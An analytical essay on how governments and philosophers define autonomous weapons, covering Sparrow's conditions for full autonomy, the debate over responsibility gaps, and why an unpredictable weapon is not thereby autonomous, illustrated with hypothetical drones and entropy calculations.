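In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International calls autonomous weapons "no longer a hypothetical future threat". In 2016, France had denied that they existed, even though weapons that hunt for radars were already decades old. Engineers made progress between the two statements, but the statements also rest on different definitions.

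The main criticism of the demanding definitions is that they let governments renounce autonomous weapons without giving anything up. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review new weapons, called the British definition "narrow and futuristic" in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* and argued that it undermined Britain's pledge. In another paper, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, the group warned that such pledges could look progressive while placing no limit on weapons of "greater and greater autonomy".

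The charge is logically sound. Under its 2017 doctrine, Britain could have bought a thousand radar-hunting drones without breaking its pledge, because these drones only match signals against a list. The pledge therefore had a gap, but this doesn't show that ministers wanted one.

Taddeo and Blanchard concede that a forward-looking definition might let regulators prepare for the technology before it arrives. They think the drawbacks outweigh this benefit, because such a definition draws attention away from weapons that armies have now or will have soon, and leads officials to classify those weapons as "automatic" and scrutinize them less. A House of Lords committee had already found that Britain's definition differed from those of its partners. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, made the same complaint to Parliament and added that the definition's standard might be impossible to meet.

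Taddeo and Blanchard nonetheless fault the American and Red Cross definitions for leaving out learning, since a weapon that keeps learning after its legal review is no longer quite the one the lawyers reviewed. Their own definition includes the ability to learn but does not require it.

A high threshold has some merit. A machine that could work out why its commander cared about the valley would differ from the radar-hunting drone far more than the drone differs from a mine. The ministry was right that such machines would raise new moral and legal problems. If one attacked the wrong thing, investigators might have to ask whether it had misunderstood its orders or disobeyed them, which makes no sense to ask about a drone that works from a list of signals.

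A high threshold also protects defensive weapons that armed forces have used for years from a ban on autonomous weapons. A witness who proposed a functional definition to a UK Parliament committee acknowledged that it covered air defences on warships, protective weapons on tanks and, in a rudimentary way, mines. Navies would be unlikely to welcome a treaty that banned these air defences, because they are a ship's last defence against missiles.

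But a government can exempt the Phalanx without requiring autonomous weapons to be intelligent. Norway's 2017 description covered weapons that search for, identify and attack targets with no operator intervening, but excluded highly automatic ones that work within tight limits of space and time. The difference in kind between machines that understand and other machines is a good reason to have a separate term for the first group, but not to call them "fully autonomous" in a public pledge, where many listeners will take the words to cover a drone that finds its own targets.

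### What Britain, France and China say now

Britain has dropped the test of understanding. Its 2017 doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, is no longer in force, and the government's page for it directs readers to a general publication on air power. In 2022 the government adopted a new policy that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" are unacceptable. In *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, the campaign group Article 36 welcomed the admission that limits were needed but found the policy short on detail.

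In 2024 the United Kingdom repeated the old pledge in its *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, but redefined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement "or outside of human responsibility and accountability". It said no state should develop them. The part about accountability may add little, because Britain also holds that nobody can remove human responsibility for using a weapon, however autonomous it is, so no weapon could operate outside that responsibility. The definition therefore depends mainly on what counts as "context-appropriate", which varies with the purpose of the attack, the surroundings, the threat and the time available.

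The British government has been reluctant to go beyond this. Its 2023 statement, *Characterization of LAWS*, warns that definitions risk "drawing arbitrary lines". In April 2024 a defence minister, the Earl of Minto, told the House of Lords that states with no respect for the law could use a definition to constrain responsible ones, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons*. That is almost the reverse of the complaint by the campaign group Article 36 that the British definition constrained nobody.

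The policy may still be changing. The ministry began a review of its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026. In June the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested that removing the human from the decision might be necessary in exceptional circumstances, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. Britain has changed prime ministers since then. A defence minister, Luke Pollard, has told Parliament that humans must be involved in using weapons that detect, select and engage targets (UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*). Britain plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). The government made this plan after it had dropped the old definition, so the plan is weak evidence that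 the definition was a ruse.

France has moved towards the functional approach. In September 2025 it was one of 42 states that declared the UN draft ready for negotiation, as Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* recounts. The states' *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Britain did not sign, describes the draft as a coherent set of elements for an instrument.

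China's latest statement, a brief one, appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The Chinese delegate welcomes the expert group's report and supports further rule-making under the convention, but neither repeats nor withdraws the five characteristics.

All three countries joined the consensus on paragraph 25 of that report, which does not require understanding, learning or a severed link with commanders. A government could still try to restore its old conditions before the group's mandate ends in 2028.

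Unpredictability is now one of the proposed grounds for banning an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. After the November conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Such proposals imply that some autonomous weapons are predictable.

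### The radar-hunting drone under each definition

The basic drone works from its list of radar signals. The improved version has the neural network for camera images and adjusts its search after every flight. Neither version has a radio link, and nobody intervenes after launch.

| Definition | Basic drone | Improved drone |
|---|---|---|
| US directive and UN paragraph 25 | Autonomous | Autonomous |
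| Britain, 2011 to 2018 | Automated | Automated |
| France, 2016 | Probably not autonomous | Doubtful |
| China, 2018 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| NATO | Automated | Probably autonomous |
| Britain, 2024 | Depends on the crew's part | Depends on the crew's part |

The improvements matter under NATO's definition. The crew of the basic drone cannot say which vehicle it will hit, but someone who knew the list, the flight path and when each radar would transmit could work it out, so the outcome is predictable in the sense NATO seems to intend. The improved drone acts on knowledge it has acquired, and its route changes with experience.

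France's wording is harder to apply. France probably did not mean to include the basic drone, since it declared that autonomous weapons did not exist when radar-hunters such as Israel's Harpy already did. Yet its wording could be read to cover that drone, which has no radio and therefore no link to the chain of command, because France expected such weapons to learn but did not strictly require it. The improved drone does learn, though it still looks for the kind of target that people gave it.

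Neither drone meets China's definition, which requires indiscriminate effect, because both discriminate between targets. As the camera software gets better at telling a radar vehicle from a lorry, the drone's effects become less indiscriminate.

Under Britain's 2024 wording, whether a drone has appropriate human involvement can change from one flight to the next. Britain could reasonably call the involvement appropriate if officers have checked that the area contains no civilian radars and a named commander is accountable for the launch, but not if they send the same drone over a busy port with last year's list of signals.

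Under Britain's older definition, the drone would count as autonomous only if it understood why the army wanted the radars destroyed. It might then leave a radar alone because the transports had already crossed the valley. That would take far more intelligence than either version has, but the drone would still be serving the commander's purpose.

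## What does Robert Sparrow's definition of a fully autonomous weapon require?

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007), a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, describes an agent whose ends are in some sense its own. This makes it more independent than the aircraft in Britain's old definition, which could work out why its commander cared about the valley but was still working for the commander. Sparrow wanted to know who should be held responsible for a war crime that a machine had decided to commit, and he shaped his account of autonomy to fit that question.

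He gives no one-line definition of a fully autonomous weapon. At one point he even uses the phrase in nearly the official sense, when he predicts pressure to let weapons choose targets and fire in a "fully autonomous" mode. The more demanding idea comes from two passages, one about what future weapons will be able to do and one about what makes any agent autonomous. Together they yield five conditions:

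1. The machine makes its own decisions, for instance about its target or how to approach it.
2. It acts for reasons, and so not at random.
3. Those reasons depend on its own internal states, which Sparrow calls "desires", "beliefs" and "values", keeping the quotation marks.
4. It has a significant capacity to form and revise those beliefs by itself, and it learns from experience.
5. Its ends are ones that it has itself, in some sense, chosen, by reasoning from its own past experience.

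The first four conditions describe future weapons. Sparrow takes this description from others, including the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He says in a note that if he is exaggerating what the machines will be able to do, others are too. The fifth condition comes from his definition of a fully autonomous agent, which applies to people as well as machines. He calls an agent autonomous if its actions originate in it and reflect its ends, and fully autonomous if it has also chosen those ends.

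The step from the fourth condition to the fifth is bigger than it looks, because the fourth covers revising beliefs but not desires or values. A machine could learn where radar crews tend to hide without ever reconsidering whether to destroy their radars. Sparrow finds it unclear how far future weapons' autonomy will go beyond the fourth condition, and at what point a weapon would really be making the decisions people hand to it. He doesn't try to settle the matter, since philosophers still disagree about what autonomy is in human beings.

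None of the five conditions concerns an operator. Sparrow's definition therefore doesn't line up with the official classes, and a weapon could fly for hours with nobody watching and meet only the first condition. He also thinks that a version of his problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose AI display labels the objects around the aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot selects the target, so the weapon would not count as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. But if the label was wrong, or even "deliberately" misleading, it is no longer obvious that the pilot should be held responsible for the death.

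### The aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

In Sparrow's main example, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. He stipulates that nothing goes wrong technically: the aircraft makes no targeting error, its orders are not confused, and it knows what the bombs will do. It also has reasons for the attack. Sparrow suggests it might have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it might want to frighten other soldiers who are watching, test its weapons, or avenge robot "comrades" that the enemy recently destroyed. A human pilot who did the same would be charged with a war crime.

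Sparrow presents this aircraft complete, but starting with a simpler one makes it easier to see what each condition adds. Suppose the aircraft meets only the first condition. It searches an area for columns of soldiers and attacks whichever it finds, much as the radar-hunting drone attacks whichever radar matches its list. It bombs the surrendering column because it cannot recognise a surrender. This is just as terrible for the soldiers, but the aircraft did not knowingly bomb people who were surrendering.

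An aircraft that also meets the second condition registers the surrender and bombs the column because no troops are free to guard prisoners. If a platoon had been nearby, the aircraft would have held its fire. Its behaviour is responsive to reasons, even if they are bad ones, in the sense that it would change in a fitting way if the relevant facts changed.

The third condition makes the decision depend on the particular machine. Two aircraft of the same model could observe the same column and act differently because one stores an estimate that friendly troops are ten minutes away and the other an estimate of two hours. Or their estimates might match, but one might be set to give more weight to the danger of prisoners escaping. To explain why one bombed and the other waited, an investigator would have to examine each aircraft's stored estimates and settings, though an engineer could still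 have typed in all of them.

The machine's own history begins to matter with the fourth condition. Over a month of missions, the aircraft has seen several groups of soldiers surrender and then pick up their rifles again, so it has raised its estimate of how dangerous prisoners are. Nobody at the factory gave it that estimate, and a copy that had spent the month elsewhere might have spared the column. But the aircraft still has the goal the army built it to pursue, which is victory with few losses on its own side.

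Most of the motives on Sparrow's list fit this description. An army might want to save on guards, frighten the enemy or find out how well its bombs work, and the aircraft has only chosen an appalling way to do so. Revenge is the exception. If the aircraft had reasoned from its own experiences that avenging the other robots was worthwhile for its own sake, it would meet the fifth condition.

Sparrow explains in a note that the machine need not represent any of these reasons, including revenge, to itself in that form. They might result from a calculation that weighs battlefield factors, and he is describing how an observer would interpret the result. He calls this the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. He adds that engineers could plausibly give a weapon objectives that led to such a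 bombing, such as taking account of friendly casualties. What looks like revenge could then be a number that rises whenever the enemy shoots down a robot. Sparrow's story leaves open where the aircraft's end came from, and therefore whether the aircraft meets the fifth condition.

### Who answers for the bombing?

Sparrow argues that if an act originates in an agent and serves that agent's own ends, nobody else can be responsible for it. He applies this to the people whom a court might try for the bombing. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on that risk. And the more autonomous the aircraft is, the more it can make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after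 leaving home.

The next candidate for responsibility is the commander who sent the aircraft, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But unlike a shell, an autonomous machine makes choices, which orders influence but don't determine. That leaves the machine itself, which Sparrow thinks nobody could punish unless it could suffer.

Sparrow considers this a serious problem because he thinks the ethics of conduct in war require that someone can justly be held responsible for the people a war kills. He says this is the least an army owes its enemies, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it. He therefore considers it wrong to use a type of weapon that typically makes it impossible to hold anyone justly responsible.

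In an interview three years later, *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, Sparrow (2010) made clear that his definition was narrow. With a remotely piloted drone, the person at the controls does the killing. He compares a robot that merely reacts to its circumstances, however sophisticated its computer, to a landmine, and says that whoever placed it, ordered its use or designed it is responsible. *Killer Robots* was about the further possibility that the robot itself decides to kill. He said that no military robot of the time was close to being able to do this.

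Taken literally, the principle that nobody else is responsible for an autonomous act is too strong. A man who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, however freely the killer acted. Sparrow concedes in a note that he has oversimplified and that people can share responsibility by assisting an agent or by creating the circumstances in which it acts. He still holds that autonomous agents' acts are their own, and that this rules out holding others responsible for them. On this view, an officer could be responsible for sending the aircraft but not for the bombing. His critics mostly dispute whether responsibility for sending the aircraft can extend to the bombing.

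### Is the argument circular?

Sparrow also argues that if people hold someone else responsible for what an agent did, they must think the agent did not act autonomously. This can look circular, because he infers from the aircraft's autonomy that the officer is not responsible, but would infer from the officer's responsibility that the aircraft was not autonomous.

The argument is not logically circular. "If the act was autonomous, nobody else is responsible" and "if somebody else is responsible, the act was not autonomous" are the same claim, just as "if it has rained, the road is wet" is equivalent to "if the road is dry, it has not rained". The argument would be circular only if we had to know who is responsible to find out whether the aircraft was autonomous, and vice versa. But investigators could in principle use the five conditions to assess its autonomy, tracing where its estimates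 and aims came from before they considered whom to blame, and a court can find a programmer negligent without any theory of autonomy.

The fifth condition is so vague that it again creates a risk of circular reasoning. Investigators who couldn't agree whether the aircraft had "in some sense" chosen its ends might be tempted to decide by asking whether it felt fair to blame the officer. Sparrow comes close to this in the interview, where he says his third scenario will arise when robots are autonomous enough that "we start to feel uncomfortable" about holding human beings responsible. That discomfort is weak evidence of autonomy, because people may also feel it when a hundred engineers worked on complicated software. Sparrow himself says that this kind of difficulty is no different from others that large organisations cause in war.

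The backward inference also has to concern the person who is *justly* responsible, not the person an army designates. In the interview, Sparrow expects armed forces to make commanders strictly liable for every death the weapon causes, including deaths they could not have foreseen or prevented. He thinks armies must do this if they use such weapons at all. But if designation were enough to show that the weapon had not acted autonomously, an army could make the aircraft non-autonomous by issuing a regulation. The UN expert group's statement that responsibility cannot pass to machines is likewise a rule about who must answer, and it leaves open how independent a machine might be.

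### Too independent for its makers, too little of an agent

The weapon that most worries Sparrow does not meet his definition of full autonomy. A fully autonomous machine would be responsible for its crimes, so there would be no gap in responsibility. It would also be a person in the moral sense, and an army would have as much reason to mourn its loss as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines.

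Sparrow is more concerned with entities that fall between things with little or no autonomy and full moral agents. A mine, for example, has little or no autonomy, so whoever placed it is responsible for a death it causes. The entities in between have internal states that "function as ends". They are complex enough that their acts no longer belong to the people who set them going, but not developed enough as moral agents to be fully responsible themselves. Sparrow says that both boundaries are fuzzy, and he thinks children belong in this region. He finds it easy to imagine machines becoming complex enough to enter it, but hard to imagine them becoming full moral agents.

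The region produces a responsibility gap only if people stop being responsible before the machine starts to be. The link between autonomy and responsibility doesn't guarantee that. As a machine became more independent, its share of responsibility might grow exactly as fast as the share of its makers and commanders shrank, so that together they would always bear all of it.

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, goes further and denies that there is a middle ground between a weapon that is an agent in the morally relevant sense and one that isn't. If the weapon isn't an agent, people are responsible for the harm to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted differently. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. If the weapon is an agent, it is responsible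 for the harm itself, and switching it off or making it fight might wrong it. Robillard's longer paper, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), calls it incoherent to imagine a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them.

The example of a guard dog suggests that something can be the origin of an act without being answerable for it. When a dog bites a postman, nobody commanded the bite, and the dog was pursuing something that mattered to it, yet no sensible person thinks it guilty. Robillard also allows that a weapon's responsibility would be in proportion to its degree of autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with a strict either-or. But the dog is an awkward example for Sparrow too, because it shows that a person can still be responsible for what a creature in the middle region does. The dog's owner, for instance, is responsible for the bite if he left the gate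 open.

Other philosophers focus on whether a machine could itself be responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends the view that future military robots could be responsible and blameworthy, in which case they would fall outside Sparrow's responsibility gap. Mukerji (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Drones*, rejects Sparrow's argument but keeps his conclusion, on the principle that only subjects capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices. This principle has the advantage of not depending on a responsibility gap, since it would rule out life-and-death decisions by any machine incapable of responsibility, even if its owner had agreed to take all the blame.

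### Tolerated failures

Simpson and Müller (2015) give the fullest reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They read Sparrow's idea of full autonomy as roughly Kant's, acting for reasons and choosing one's own ends. They find it very plausible that some killings fall into the middle region, but deny that killings by military robots could. Someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets them drive off alone is negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent. They argue that the same is true of anyone who arms a child soldier or a nearly autonomous robot. The blame for an unjust killing by such a robot will usually reach senior officers and politicians.

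They then describe how engineers, regulators and users already divide responsibility for dangerous things. Every engineered system has what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it ought to have once people have weighed its value against the cost of building it, the harm it may do and who would suffer that harm. For example, if a bridge is designed for vehicles of up to five tons and collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the official who inspected it is too. But if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is at fault, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

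For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets a standard. Simpson and Müller imagine a rule that no more than one patient in a thousand should hallucinate after taking the malaria drug mefloquine. One hallucinating patient doesn't show that the rate is above that limit, so someone has to count the cases across everyone who takes the drug.

They would treat armed robots in the same way. Public authorities would set how reliably a robot must attack only combatants, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it only in approved conditions. If the radar-hunting drone killed the technician at an airfield's weather radar, investigators would ask whether the standard was too lax, whether the receiver met it, and whether the crew had flown the drone where it wasn't approved to go.

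The standard need not require perfection. Simpson and Müller give the example of a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. They would permit such errors if the robots exposed non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk were as low as the technology allows. If everyone has done what the standard requires, nobody is to blame for the deaths that still occur.

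That leaves some killings with nobody to blame, which Simpson and Müller accept. They make this easier to accept by separating responsibility from blame. A drug company may owe compensation to a patient harmed by its product even though it was right to sell it. For Sparrow, holding someone responsible means treating them as a proper object of praise or blame, so compensation alone would probably not satisfy him. But he also grants that accidents happen in war, and he objects only to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. His objection might not cover a well-tested drone that makes a small number of recognition errors. Simpson and Müller have the stronger argument about weapons whose ends people have fixed.

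Simpson and Müller's scheme fits the case of the surrendering soldiers less well. A failure rate measures how often a machine misses a goal people set, and testers can estimate it because the goal stays the same. Sparrow's aircraft hit what it aimed at, and if it had changed its goals since its last test, the measured rate might be little help in predicting what it would do next. Simpson and Müller could answer that an army would be negligent to field such a machine. That seems right about the generals, but it brings Simpson and Müller close to Sparrow's conclusion that nobody should field it.

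Simpson and Müller also leave Sparrow's definition largely intact. They conjecture that the cases that trouble Sparrow differ from the ordinary malfunctions they tolerate in whether the system can decide on its own ends. A machine that lacks this ability may do something equivalent to weighing reasons, but programmers have set its ends and it cannot revise them. This is close to Sparrow's fifth condition. They add that their case doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the conjecture is right, though, an aircraft that met only the first four conditions would be an engineered system like the bridge, and the middle region would start at a higher level of autonomy than Sparrow supposed.

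### The looser definition of 2016

In *Robots and respect*, published nine years after *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2016) adopted a much less demanding definition. An autonomous weapon is one that people can task with identifying possible targets and choosing which to attack, without human oversight. It must also be complex enough that, even when it is working properly, people cannot be sure what or whom it will attack, or why.

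The first part of Sparrow's definition is close to the Pentagon's. He added the second part to exclude automatic systems, among which he counts the Phalanx, and to pick out weapons whose behaviour people would struggle to explain without taking the intentional stance and hypothesising about "its" "reasons" (the quotation marks are his). His typical case is a weapon whose behaviour comes largely from machine learning or from genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a program and keep the ones that perform best. A complex enough robot that used neither would also qualify.

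The basic radar-hunting drone appears to fail the second part of Sparrow's definition. Its crew cannot say which vehicle it will hit, but they know the reason will be that the vehicle's signal is on the list. The version that uses a neural network for camera images has a better claim to meet this part. If it flew past one lorry and dived at another, an engineer might suggest that it "took the folded ladder for an antenna", which is a hypothesis about its reasons. The drone could qualify in this way even if the army had set all its goals.

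The new definition keeps only the first of the five 2007 conditions more or less intact. Acting for reasons that depend on internal states is now a matter of how observers explain the machine. Learning is typical but not necessary, and the weapon no longer has to choose its own ends. Sparrow does not claim that the new definition is truer than the old one. In 2016 he placed weapons on a spectrum from the anti-personnel mine to human beings and hypothetical machines with human-level intelligence. At the far end he put the strongest definition of autonomy, citing his own 2007 paper. Under that definition, a weapon would have to be a moral agent with free will and responsibility for its actions. He observed that if autonomous weapons are just elaborate mines, it is hard to see why they cause such concern, and if they must have human capacities, there may seem to be nothing to worry about yet.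 He wanted a definition that picked out the interesting cases between these extremes without prejudging the debate about them.

Sparrow calls his definition "rough-and-ready" and says that it lets him avoid a long argument about the precise nature of machine autonomy. He refers readers to his 2007 paper *Killer Robots* for that argument, but there he left the deeper questions to the centuries-old debate about the will.

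Sparrow could avoid the issue in 2016 because his case against the weapons had changed. His main argument was now that sending a robot to kill people expresses disrespect for their humanity, which could be true even if the robot is only a tool of the officer who launches it. He acknowledged that his earlier argument about responsibility had proved controversial, and he suspected that it needed a richer idea of autonomy than the one he was now using. He thought some of the weapons then in development would probably have no agency at all.

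The drawback of the looser definition is that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on who is observing it. An engineer with access to the software might explain every attack without mentioning reasons, while the soldiers under fire could make sense of the same weapon only by guessing at its goals. Sparrow does not say whose uncertainty counts. If it is the engineer's, a better diagnostic tool could make a weapon stop being autonomous without changing the weapon itself.

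## Why is an unpredictable weapon not for that reason autonomous?

A weapon is unpredictable if an observer cannot, for whatever reason, say beforehand what it will do. Sparrow's 2016 definition of an autonomous weapon includes some uncertainty of this kind, but only alongside the ability to choose targets. In *Killer Robots* he had already argued that unpredictability alone does not make a weapon autonomous.

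In the official sense of the word, a weapon is autonomous if it selects targets by itself, whether or not people can predict what it will do. Nobody can say exactly where an artillery shell will land in a gusty wind, but the shell doesn't select a target. A ship's Phalanx gun does select targets when it runs by itself, even though the crew knows fairly well what it will shoot at. Unpredictability is harder to separate from autonomy in the sense of self-government. People who govern their own lives often surprise others, so a machine that surprised its makers might seem to be starting to govern itself.

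### Dice, smart bombs and child soldiers

Sparrow expects future weapons to follow programmed rules but still to act in important circumstances in ways nobody can predict. He adds that they will not act at random, and that "mere randomness provides no support for a claim to autonomy". He ties autonomy to acting for reasons. Unpredictability is a likely by-product, since a machine that learns and revises its beliefs will soon do things its makers did not expect.

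He gives no argument for the remark about randomness, and it hardly needs one. If engineers replaced a drone's targeting program with a random number generator, nobody could predict its attacks, but there would be less reason than before to say the drone decided anything.

In discussing whether the officer who sent a weapon is responsible for what it does, Sparrow also argues that autonomy must be more than unpredictability. If autonomy meant only that people couldn't predict what a weapon would do, using an autonomous weapon would be no different from firing artillery that may land off target. It would also follow that the more autonomous a weapon became, the less confident its users could be that it would attack what they intended. But people normally regard "smart" weapons as the more reliable way to hit an enemy, and hope that later ones will distinguish soldiers from civilians.

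This argument has two weaknesses. First, a guided bomb may be reliable because it chooses so little, since it steers to a point that a person picked. We could then learn nothing from its good record about weapons that pick their own targets. Second, the argument treats unpredictability and unreliability as the same thing. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), which clarifies terms used in discussions of trust in autonomous systems, separates them because a failure can be predictable. For example, a bomb that always lands two hundred metres short is predictable but useless. The radar-hunting drone may be reliable, hitting an enemy radar on nearly every flight, even though its crew cannot predict which vehicle it will hit.

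The argument can be repaired by supposing that the army improves the drone so that it ignores decoys and rules out civilian radars. The drone then does more of the choosing, and the crew can be more confident that whatever it hits will be an enemy radar. The drone's independence and the crew's confidence could not increase together if independence were only a lack of confidence.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is more persuasive, because nobody doubts that a child can act independently. He observes that sending a child to kill a particular person might be more reliable than dropping a bomb from a great height. The child will probably kill the right person but might not, and Sparrow thinks this possibility is inherent in the child's capacity for autonomous action.

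Suppose a bomb kills its target six times in ten and a child soldier nine times in ten. If autonomy were unpredictability, the bomb would be more autonomous than the child. But the child is independent because of why he fails. A bomb misses because of wind or a bent fin, whereas the child may have recognised the target as a neighbour or found that he could not go through with the killing. A child soldier can therefore kill reliably without being under his commander's control. Sparrow says the deaths that child armies cause are in a sense indiscriminate "without necessarily being random".

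### Where unpredictability comes from

An observer may fail to predict what a weapon will do because its mechanism involves chance, its surroundings change, the observer does not know how it works, or the weapon has learned something since its release. Of these, only learning has much to do with autonomy, and even learning is only loosely related to it.

Chance can enter a machine by accident, for example through electrical noise, or by design. *FlyAI* (2024) proposes making an AI system less predictable by injecting the responses of a living fly into its decisions. This would make the system harder to predict, but it would be odd to say that the system had gained any control over its own conduct, since the added variation comes from a fly that knows nothing about the decisions.

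A weapon's surroundings make it unpredictable even if its mechanism is simple and fully understood. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that, because an autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches its target profile, the user cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. In war, the enemy makes this even harder to predict by using decoys, hacking and false signals. All of this also applies to a contact mine, which is unpredictable because nobody knows who will step on it.

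Whether a weapon is predictable depends on the observer, who may not understand how it works. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines unpredictability as people's inability to foresee precisely and consistently which actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. It quotes a short proof that nobody could accurately predict a superintelligence, meaning a system more intelligent than any person. Anyone who could predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system. The proof is incomplete, because people can often predict a decision from someone's past conduct without being able to work it out for themselves. Even if the proof is sound, a still more intelligent observer might predict the same system easily, and this would not make the system any less independent.

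How predictable a system seems also depends on the level of detail the observer considers. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) compares intelligent systems to physical processes whose outcome people can foresee without following every atom. People can usually predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. A crew may be sure that the drone will find a radar without knowing whether it will search the river or the ridge first.

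Learning after release bears on a weapon's autonomy because Sparrow's conditions include forming and revising beliefs and learning from experience. This is true even when the learning makes the weapon easier to predict. For example, a drone that used to wander may fly straight to the nearest bridge every time once it has learned that radar crews hide under bridges. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) claims only that autonomous AI systems tend to be less predictable than passive ones, which is plausible. If a weapon keeps surprising its makers, they have a reason to examine how it reaches its choices, but the cause could be a loose wire.

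### Three vehicles and four ways of choosing

An invented example shows that we learn little about how a weapon chooses its target by measuring how unpredictable it is. An enemy radar vehicle, command truck and fuel lorry stand in a field, and a drone has enough explosive for one of them.

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. H is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for three equally likely outcomes, and 0 if one outcome is certain.

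Weapon A rolls a die. On a one or two it attacks the radar vehicle, on a three or four the command truck, and on a five or six the fuel lorry. An observer faces 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which target it will attack.

Weapon B ranks the vehicles by values it learned on earlier missions and attacks the highest-ranked one. The observer cannot see these values and has no reason to expect one vehicle more than another, so the uncertainty is again 1.58 bits. Weapon C has attacked the radar vehicle in every such situation, and the observer knows that it always will in the same circumstances, so the uncertainty is 0.

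Measured in bits, B looks just like A, the die-thrower, and quite unlike C. But if an engineer reads B's stored values and finds that the radar vehicle has the highest, the engineer has 0 bits of uncertainty about B and C, but still 1.58 bits about A. Reading the values does not change B. An observer who has only watched B for a while might fall in between. If that observer gives the radar vehicle a probability of 80 per cent and each of the other two targets 10 per cent, the uncertainty is about 0.92 bits.

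Now suppose medics carry wounded soldiers into the radar vehicle, and every drone's camera records it. The ICRC notes that the law of war forbids attacks on wounded, sick or surrendering people, including enemy soldiers. This gives a weapon a reason to spare the vehicle, if the weapon can respond to such a reason.

Weapon A still attacks the radar vehicle with probability one in three, because the presence of wounded people doesn't affect the die. Weapon B's choice changes only if its learned values give enough weight to avoiding harm to wounded people. If Weapon C follows a fixed rule to attack the radar vehicle, it will do so again. But if it chose the radar vehicle every time because that did the most damage to the enemy with an acceptable loss of life, it will now attack the command truck instead. The observer's figure of 0 bits was the same for both versions of C, because no earlier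 mission had involved wounded people.

An unpredictable weapon can fail to be autonomous even if its own internal state fixes its choices, so the die-thrower does not fail only because a die is outside its control. Weapon D, for example, chooses targets with a pseudo-random generator, a fixed calculation whose results look like chance. D stores a number from 0 to 15. For each attack, it multiplies the number by 5, adds 3, divides by 16 and stores the remainder as its new number. It then divides the new number by 3 and attacks the radar vehicle if the remainder is 0, the command truck if it is 1 and the fuel lorry if it is 2. If the stored number starts at 7, the next four are 6, 1, 8 and 11, so D attacks the radar vehicle, then the command truck, then the fuel lorry twice.

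An observer who has no idea which number D has stored faces about 1.58 bits of uncertainty, while someone who knows the number and the rule faces none. The stored number is an internal state that determines every attack, but it gives D no reason for any of them, because it neither estimates anything in the field nor represents anything D is trying to achieve. So when Sparrow says that an autonomous machine's reasons depend on its internal states, those states have to work as beliefs, desires or values, and not just cause the behaviour.

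| Weapon | Uncertainty for an outsider | Uncertainty for an engineer with full access | Does evidence of wounded people change its choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: throws a die | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | No |
| B: ranks by learned values | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | Yes, if its values give harm to the wounded enough weight |
| C: always picks the radar vehicle | 0 bits | 0 bits | Depends on why it picks the radar vehicle |
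| D: pseudo-random | About 1.58 bits | 0 bits | No |

This test shows whether a choice depends on facts that matter to some end, whoever set the end and however bad it is. A weapon can therefore pass it without being self-governing or humane. Engineers could add a rule to weapon A that cancels any attack if the camera detects a stretcher, and A would then respond to the wounded without having any ends of its own. A machine built to spread terror might head for the wounded *because* they were wounded.

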